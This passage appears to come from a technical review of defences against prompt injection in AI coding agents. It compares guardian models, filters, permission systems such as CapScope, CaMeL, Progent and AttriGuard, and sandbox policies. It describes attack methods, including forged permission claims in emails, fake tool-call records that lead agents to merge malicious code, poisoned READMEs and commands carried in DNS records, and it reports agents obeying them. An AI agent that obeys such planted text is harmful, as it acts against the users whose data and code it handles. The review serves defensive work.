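| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The passage Schneier quotes doesn't specify whether the attacker could revise a payload between attempts, which matters as much as the rate itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

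According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the newer model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a graphical screen. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in its products.

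The type of task can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 200 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. An average rate can therefore fail to reveal a few tasks on which the agent is easy to hijack.

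TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6. The failure rate was low when the attack arrived in the chat and higher when it arrived through tools and outside content, the route that matters for a coding agent. OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6 with the automated attacker GPT-Red, which Wallace notes was trained less on attacks that involve images or take several turns. Multi-stage attacks are therefore a likely weak spot.

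OpenAI has since published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a note added on 9 September, OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. This is equally true of injection tests. Google has been less specific, and its card for Gemini 3 made only relative claims, according to VentureBeat.

A newer model isn't always an improvement. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for reporting beneath a reassuring headline that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the Gray Swan comparison, so whether a newer model looks better depends on the test and on which older model it is compared with. Anyone choosing a model should look for results on the type of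 task the agent will do.

### A guardian that rewrites skills

A developer can have a second model clean the text before the main model reads it, instead of making the main model more resistant. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) call this second model a guardian in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*. In the static version, the guardian rewrites every skill once, before the session begins. In the dynamic version, the agent must ask the guardian each time it needs to read a skill, and the guardian returns a cleaned copy without knowing the user's task.

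They tested both versions on 139 combinations of a task and an injection, and counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the injected action. They measured task completion on 100 of the combinations.

| Agent | Attack success: no guardian | Static | Dynamic | Tasks completed: no guardian | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
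| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| OpenCode, Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |

Both versions worked better than warning the main agent. With Sonnet 4.5, a list of 48 security rules in the system prompt lowered the attack success rate from 36.0% to 26.6%. A warning that named the exact attack, which no real defender could write in advance, lowered it only to 23.0%. Keeping the agent from reading the malicious text at all evidently helps.

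The two versions differ more when the attacker changes the wording. Fujinuma and colleagues had a language model search for new ways to present the same instructions, for example as a precondition for using the skill. They also translated the skills into Spanish and Japanese. They then counted how many of 43 combinations that were especially vulnerable to the new versions could be attacked successfully with at least one form of the attack.

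| | No guardian | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks only | 55.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Original or any new version | 81.4% | 39.5% | 18.6% |

The dynamic guardian performed better, but neither version was tested against an attacker trying to beat it. The search selected wording that worked on an agent without a guardian. A guardian is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker could tailor the text to get past the guardian first. The 18.6% figure is probably too low for that kind of attacker.

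Cleaning can also remove useful material. The static guardian deleted all 150 supporting documents and merged what it kept into the main skill files. A skill for making presentations lost about half its content. On the 43 vulnerable combinations, with the original attacks, the agent completed 25 tasks with no guardian, 22 with the static one and 17 with the dynamic one. The paper also reports 95% completion with either guardian when it combines several versions of the attack. That figure seems to count a task as completed if the agent finished it under any version, so it doesn't show that a guardian improves the agent's work.

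The dynamic guardian was weakest when the agent asked for a skill's complete documentation at once. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with one exchange and in 3% of those with three or more. A developer could make the guardian answer narrower questions, though this would add more delay. The static version adds no delay during the session, but somebody has to rerun it after every update to a skill. As built, both guardians protect only skill files. In AIR's demonstration, the skill's own files were clean and the harmful instructions were on a website, so a guardian would also have to screen fetched pages.

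### Filters

A filter accepts or rejects text without rewriting it. Nasr and colleagues' search got past every filter they tried, and in the ReadSecBench test most scanners either missed the payloads or also flagged clean files. Results look much better in a small comparison in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, where Protect AI's filter missed 1 of 15 injections and flagged none of 20 harmless texts. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 4 of the injections. A filter from the company deepset caught all 15 but flagged 6 of the harmless texts.

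But the 15 injections were fixed texts, mostly of well-known types, and 20 harmless texts are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

Attacks that avoid the usual vocabulary are even harder to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had permission to act, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, measured as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

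This test was hard for a filter, and perhaps unfair, because Prompt Guard is designed to detect injections, not claims of permission. A filter trained on such claims might separate the two groups, but the email alone wouldn't show whether the claim was true or what the user had asked for. A filter is useful against copied, old-fashioned injections, but for anything subtler it needs at least the user's request alongside the text.

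### Several models as a joint check

Models tend to fail on the same attacks, so a developer can't rely on one model to stop an attack that gets past another. In the PoisonedSkills experiment, about three times as many payloads got past all three models as would be expected if the models failed independently.

False claims of permission transfer particularly well between models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote their best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sent them unchanged to assistants running other models. The success rate was 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 63.3% with GPT-5.4. If every model received the same emails, at least 63.3 + 92.6 − 100 = 55.9% of them must have succeeded against both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a joint check by those two models would have missed more than half of these attacks.

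The models in that experiment were acting as assistants, and they might be more suspicious as reviewers. A panel could also block more harmless actions than a single reviewer, up to 15% if each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% and any objection blocks the action. Different models are more likely to complement each other if they see different evidence, for example if one reads the document while another sees only the user's request and the proposed action. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and Fujinuma and colleagues always used the same model as both agent and guardian.

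### The argument from false context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise an objection that applies to every defence in this section. Suppose someone emails an assistant asking it to pay a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the assistant should pay depends on whether the approval is real, and an assistant that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

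Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be passed on. They apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a harmful action look appropriate by misrepresenting any of these factors, for example by forging the sender or inventing a permission.

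They then prove a simple result. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker made it up. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both. Therefore

P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. Training can change p, but it can't change the sum.

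The proof is correct, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the proof doesn't show they exist in every deployment. It also assumes that people agree on which action is appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also predict that such situations will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't support it.

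The theorem also doesn't imply that the two errors are equally harmful. Suppose a fraudulent refund would cost a company €2,000, while wrongly refusing a genuine one would cause a delay costing €20. Refusing is cheaper if more than about 1% of such requests are fraudulent, because 20 / (2,000 + 20) ≈ 1%. An agent that refuses doubtful payments and carries out doubtful calendar changes will still make mistakes, but most of them will do little harm.

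The experiment with forged emails is the strongest evidence that the problem is practical. In each of 150 scenarios, the user asked for something that didn't involve sending email, such as a summary. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the assistant's system prompt, feedback after each attempt, and three separate runs of up to 15 emails each. It got the assistant, which ran the same model, to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

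But the system prompt told the assistant to send email directly when that seemed appropriate and not to ask the user first, even though asking was the easiest way to check whether the permission was real. The result is therefore good evidence about agents that have to act alone, but much weaker evidence about agents that can ask. The harmful action was also only an email, and a model might be more careful with a payment.

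Forged facts seem to have mattered more than arguments, at least against the stronger model, Sonnet 4.6. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker not to invent quotations or agreements and to rely on reasons such as the harm of waiting, it rarely succeeded against that model. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, although it sometimes broke the rule by inventing permission.

Training may teach a model to notice when permission is missing, but the evidence so far is mixed. SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails that claimed permission, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. It also flagged 54.6% of a separate set of injections as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results cover only one training method, though, and the original model was already sending about half the replies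 it should have withheld. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend training on pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised.

Clearer instructions helped more. In tests without an attacker, an assistant received two requests in the same email thread, only one of which the user had authorised. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that all outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. Examples of normal requests also reduced the share of requests beyond its task that Sonnet 4.6 carried out, from 29.9% to 7.0%. An attacker who can shape those early examples could use them to widen the range of requests the agent treats as normal.

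Those who favour detection argue that a detector doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true if it can recognise that an action depends on an unverified claim. The agent can then check the claim, for example by searching the user's sent mail for the quoted message, verifying a digital signature or asking the user. Once a trusted check separates the real approval from the forged one, the theorem no longer applies to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but point out that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number.

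When an attacker publishes a package, its README can truthfully name the package, the publisher and the install command, and every check of those statements will succeed. The only false part is the suggestion that the package is safe to run, which the agent can't verify from the README.

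## Choosing defences that limit what the agent can do

A developer who can't tell whether a package is safe can still decide what it will be able to reach when it runs. Defences of this kind start from the assumption that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and they limit what the agent can do afterwards. The chance of harm then has two factors:

P(harm) = P(agent attempts the action) × P(the rules permit it, given that the agent attempts it)

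Rewording and revising a payload makes the agent more likely to attempt the action the attacker wants. If the permission check doesn't depend on the attacker's text, better wording can't make the check more likely to allow that action. Once the agent attempts the action every time, the attacker has nothing more to gain from rewriting.

An agent can still do harm through actions that the rules permit. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks a coding agent to review a proposed change and merge it. The attacker writes the description of the change so that part of it imitates the framework's record of an earlier tool call. The agent concludes that it has already inspected the code and found it harmless, so it merges the malicious code. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. A rule that allows merges the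 user has asked for wouldn't have stopped the attack.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, a permission system for coding agents that divide a task among several sub-agents. They built it on Pi, an open-source agent framework. A session goes as follows:

1. A language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
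2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a list of permissions, which is the ceiling for the whole session.
3. The main agent receives its own permissions, which may cover only reading.
4. When the main agent delegates a subtask, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The framework grants those within the ceiling and drops the rest.
5. Before every tool call, the framework checks the permissions of the agent making the call. It blocks the call if none of them covers it.

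A permission to read or write applies to a file or folder. The framework works out where a path really leads before checking it, so the agent can't use a shortcut to get outside the permitted folder. A permission to run something specifies how the command must begin. If the agent joins several commands, the framework checks each one, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command added after them. The list of permissions is stored outside the model's context, and nothing the agent reads can add to it. A user can approve an extra permission, but Bouras and colleagues switched this option off for their experiment.

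Separate permissions matter when one part of a task needs an ability that another part could misuse. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and a poisoned test prints a message telling it to replace a signing key in a source file. The agent has to edit source files to fix the bug, so a single policy for the whole task would permit the replacement. CapScope lets the sub-agent that fixes the bug write to source files, but not the one that runs the tests and reads the message.

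Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put the payload in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The payload was an instruction to take a plausible action that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They ran every combination three times with Qwen3.5-Flash under four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in total.

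| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list covered familiar dangers such as reading password files, but it made almost no difference because the payloads contained instructions for ordinary project work.

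The injections fooled the model in about half of the runs. Under CapScope, an agent attempted the injected action in 34 runs, and the check failed to block it in 3. If better-worded injections had led to an attempt in every run and the check had blocked the same share of attempts, the attack would have succeeded in about 9% of runs (3/34).

Wording can still affect the second factor a little because of step 4. Injected text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, and so which permissions the sub-agent gets. All three successes came from the 15 runs with the payload in AGENTS.md. The payloads were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew about CapScope would probably target the delegation step, but nobody has tested such an attack.

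With CapScope, the agent completed four fewer repairs than the agent without limits. In two of its seven failures, the predicted permissions left out a file that the repair needed to change. In two others, the sub-agent running the tests found the right fix, but the main agent never passed it to a sub-agent that could make the edit. The other three runs fixed the bug but reached the time limit. Runs with CapScope also took longer, but every run contained an attack and agents often retried after a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope would slow down ordinary work.

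Permission to run a command also covers whatever that command does. Running a project's tests loads the project's code, which can then do anything the process can do, so CapScope still needs a sandbox. The file names in step 1 could also carry injected instructions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, mention a flaw in the Windsurf editor that let instructions in a file name enter the prompt and cause data theft. Bouras and colleagues did not test file names.

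### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as a form of the dual-LLM pattern. One model receives only trusted input, such as the user's request, and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks that record against a policy. The policy could let the agent summarise an email but not send anything to an address found in it.

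Progent leaves the agent's design alone and checks the name and arguments of each tool call. In an example from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, one rule allows Slack messages only to Alice. The framework blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

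A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so permissions can shrink without approval but can't grow. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, does this comparison. A misled model can propose a looser policy but can't put it into force.

Progent differs from CaMeL mainly in that it doesn't track where a value came from. If its rules allow payments to any account, it allows them whether the account number came from the user or from a forged invoice. CaMeL can distinguish the two, but the developer has to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. CaMeL also suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, which isn't the case when an agent installs a project from its README. Progent can handle that task by loosening its policy as the agent reads, but someone has to decide each time whether to trust the README.

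The original results were good for both CaMeL and Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent, compared with 39.9% without it. On another benchmark, the rates were 3.9% with Progent and 70.3% without. The agent lost little useful work in either case.

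To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request to loosen the policy when they measured these figures. The rule against growing permissions therefore wasn't protecting the agent, and the 1.0% depended on the policy-writing model not being fooled. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to loosen it, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed this review.

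Later tests support the security of both defences but show greater drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, ran Progent with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as already authorised, to try to get the policy-writing model to allow it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, while a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent and 25.8% without it. They acknowledge that the adaptive attack may have succeeded less often because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%.

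Ma and colleagues used a stronger attack, the automated search described earlier. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent, which reduced useful work by at most 7 percentage points. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most secure overall but lost the most useful work on four of the five models. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stopped every static attack but reduced task completion from 57.6% to 38.0%. The average task took 165 seconds with CaMeL, compared with 11 for the undefended agent.

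Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, the static attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the request left the choice of action to outside content, and less than 64% of the time otherwise. With Progent, the attack succeeded 11% of the time or less on every kind of task, partly because Progent's policies for the open-ended requests often allowed the agent only to read, which stopped it from installing anything.

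### When the attacker supplies false data

Attacks like the false review record are a harder test, because the agent keeps doing what the user asked. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports 108 of them on a modified AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, false data succeeded 49.1% of the time on this model, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions.

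| Defence | False data succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

Progent stopped an attack when its rules happened to restrict the value that the attacker had falsified. The strict version of CaMeL also tracks untrusted data that only influences which step runs next, and this is why it blocks so much legitimate work. The normal version has a sound design, but a programming error let 23.1% of the attacks through. When the second model extracted a value, the software lost the record of where the value came from.

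CaMeL is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent with a few fixed, high-stakes tasks, such as paying invoices. Progent is more practical for a general-purpose agent, as long as the owner accepts that some false data will get through. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but the proxy can't check the agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent often include the shell and the file editor. To cover those, the developer has to add Progent to the agent's code.

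### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, also acts on tool calls, but it has no list of permissions. It tests whether the agent would still make a call if the outside text had less power to direct it. For each call that the agent proposes:

1. A language model rewrites the outside text the agent has read. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that "you should send the file" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. The strictest setting also weakens claims that one step requires another.
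2. The agent's model receives the user's request, the agent's real actions so far and the rewritten text, and proposes the next call again.
3. If the same call appears, the framework runs the original. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. Otherwise, the framework blocks the call and reminds the agent of its task.

The agent itself still works from the original text, because rewriting loses detail. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini completed 70.6% of tasks under the normal design, but only 61.8% when He and colleagues had it work solely from rewritten text.

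No static attack on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard in the main comparison. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker had a description of AttriGuard, reports of which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| PromptArmor | 29.5 | 41.0 |
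| AttriGuard | 6.6 | 9.8 |

Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini did not help the attacker against AttriGuard. But the 6.6% rate is based on 4 cases out of 61, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information for the visit to look like a sensible part of the task. A malicious install step in a poisoned README also looks sensible if the user wants the project installed, so the agent may well propose it again after reading a neutral version of the README. He and colleagues excluded cases in which the user lets outside text decide the harmful action, such as a request to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Following a stranger's setup guide comes close to that, so the low rates are weak evidence about installation. The researchers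 also expect the method to work less well where the agent reads mostly code.

AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama. On Llama, it also reduced task completion from 59.8% to 54.4%, with a drop of about 20 points on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. These figures are for the middle setting, while the adaptive test used the strictest one. The difference is probably small, since moving to the strictest setting lowered GPT-4.1-mini's task completion by about 3 points.

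### Ordinary controls and how they fail

Most developers can't rebuild their agent, but they can restrict the machine it runs on.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, regardless of why the agent ran it, so it is the best protection against a permitted command that runs hostile code. It can fail when the agent writes a file inside the sandbox that a program outside the sandbox later uses. Codex's sandbox allowed this with package-manager settings.

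A list of allowed network destinations can stop stolen data from leaving and new instructions from arriving. But if the list includes a public code-hosting site, the attacker can open an account there and receive the data. The list also has to cover DNS lookups. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker's command arrived in a DNS record, so a filter that checked only web traffic would have let it in.

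Keys and passwords are safest on a machine that the agent can't reach. If the agent needs a key, the key should give access only to what the task requires. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack in which a poisoned GitHub issue led an agent to read private data. The agent's access token covered every project its owner had authorised, and the GitHub connector didn't require confirmation before reading individual files.

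Pinning means fixing the exact version of a package, skill or document, preferably with a hash, so that later changes aren't picked up automatically. It doesn't make the chosen version safe, and it delays security fixes along with other updates. It also fails if the pinned file fetches something that isn't pinned, as with AIR's skill, whose own files never changed.

An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own instruction files or settings. The Copilot flaw described earlier depended on such an edit, and Maloyan and Namiot write that Microsoft's fix requires the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly. A list of protected files soon becomes incomplete, because frameworks keep adding new kinds of trusted file. It is safer to list the folders where the agent may write and make everything else read-only.

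Approval prompts depend on the user's attention. If a developer answers 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is malicious, they will see a malicious one about once every 20 working days. By then they will have approved roughly a thousand harmless prompts, and few people would still be reading closely.

Confirmation prompts can mislead even attentive users. In the false-review attack, all three coding agents asked for confirmation before merging, but they based the explanation they displayed on the false record. A prompt should therefore show facts the framework has collected itself, such as the actual code change or the address a command will contact, rather than the model's account of them.

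Sometimes code runs before the user sees an approval prompt, or without one. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's configuration run code before the user was asked whether to trust the project. They also report that versions of Cursor before 2.3 ran some commands built into the shell without approval, even when the list of pre-approved commands was empty.

Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a quick way to see whether an agent has too much freedom. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

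- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that installs a stranger's project processes untrusted input and changes things, so it shouldn't also be able to reach private data. An agent that needs to do all three should have human supervision or some other reliable check.

Passing this test doesn't make an agent safe. An agent with no access to private data can still put a back door into code that other people will run. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, but files persist between sessions, so a line that an attacker gets into CLAUDE.md, as in the Context Hub experiment, can mislead a later session that has access to private data.

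### A policy for installing an unfamiliar project

Suppose a developer wants an agent to get an unfamiliar Python project running on a laptop that also holds work files and keys. The policy below uses a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the developer can delete afterwards. It also requires downloads to finish and the network to be turned off before any code from the project or its packages runs.

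| | Allowed without asking | Needs approval | Never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The copy of the project and the installed Python tools | Other documents, supplied as copies | The laptop's files, keys and other projects |
| Write | Source, build and package folders in the copy | Changes to the list of required packages | Instruction files, and settings for the agent, editor or package manager |
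| Run | Downloading prebuilt packages, then building, testing and starting the project offline | Compiled programs that came with the project | Any project code on the laptop itself |
| Contact | A proxy that only downloads from the package registry | One named file from another address | All other connections and name lookups |

The framework runs outside the virtual machine because it has to reach the language model, and it sends its commands into the virtual machine. The developer should start it from an empty folder rather than the project folder. Otherwise, it might load the project's AGENTS.md as trusted guidance or run the project's hooks directly on the laptop. The agent can still open these files as ordinary documents. The download stage accepts only prebuilt packages because building a Python package from source can run the package's code.

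The next table applies the policy to the stages of the promptware kill chain.

| Stage | What stops or limits it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Nothing | The agent reads the poisoned README |
| Privilege escalation | Nothing | The model follows it |
| Reconnaissance | The limits on reading | The attacker's code explores the virtual machine |
| Persistence | The limits on writing, and deleting the machine | The developer copies a poisoned file to the laptop |
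| Command and control | The limits on contact | Code already in the project follows a fixed plan |
| Lateral movement | No keys or accounts in the machine | The developer shares the project with a colleague |
| Action on objective | All of the limits together | The code damages the copy or produces false results |

With these limits, the agent in the 0DIN demonstration would still have believed the error message and run the initialisation step, but the script's lookup would have failed. The agent would have had to report that the project needed something from an unknown address, and the developer could have read the script before deciding whether to approve the request. Approval would have allowed only the download of a named file, not an open connection, so a hurried "yes" wouldn't have given the attacker a command line. The compiled program in the AI Now demonstration would also have needed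 approval, and even if approved would have run without network access or keys.

The policy doesn't require anyone to recognise a malicious package. If the project's list of requirements includes one, the agent will download and run it, but there will be nothing worth stealing and no way to send data out. This assumes that the virtual machine and the proxy have no flaws. None of the studies tests this combination of rules, so a developer should test it with planted fake keys and an attacker who knows the rules.

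These restrictions cause considerable inconvenience. Many projects download a model or dataset when they first start, and each download would need approval. Programs that depend on an online service, private packages, or a package with no prebuilt version won't fully work. Somebody also has to set up and maintain the proxy. If a developer is opening a project once out of curiosity, it may be easier to read the code without running it.

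The developer will probably want to use the program with a network connection and real data eventually. An installation with no suspicious activity is poor evidence that this is safe, since malicious code can stay inactive until it detects a connection. Before moving the project out of the virtual machine, the developer should pin the installed versions, read every script that ran, and give the program its own account with access only to the data it needs.
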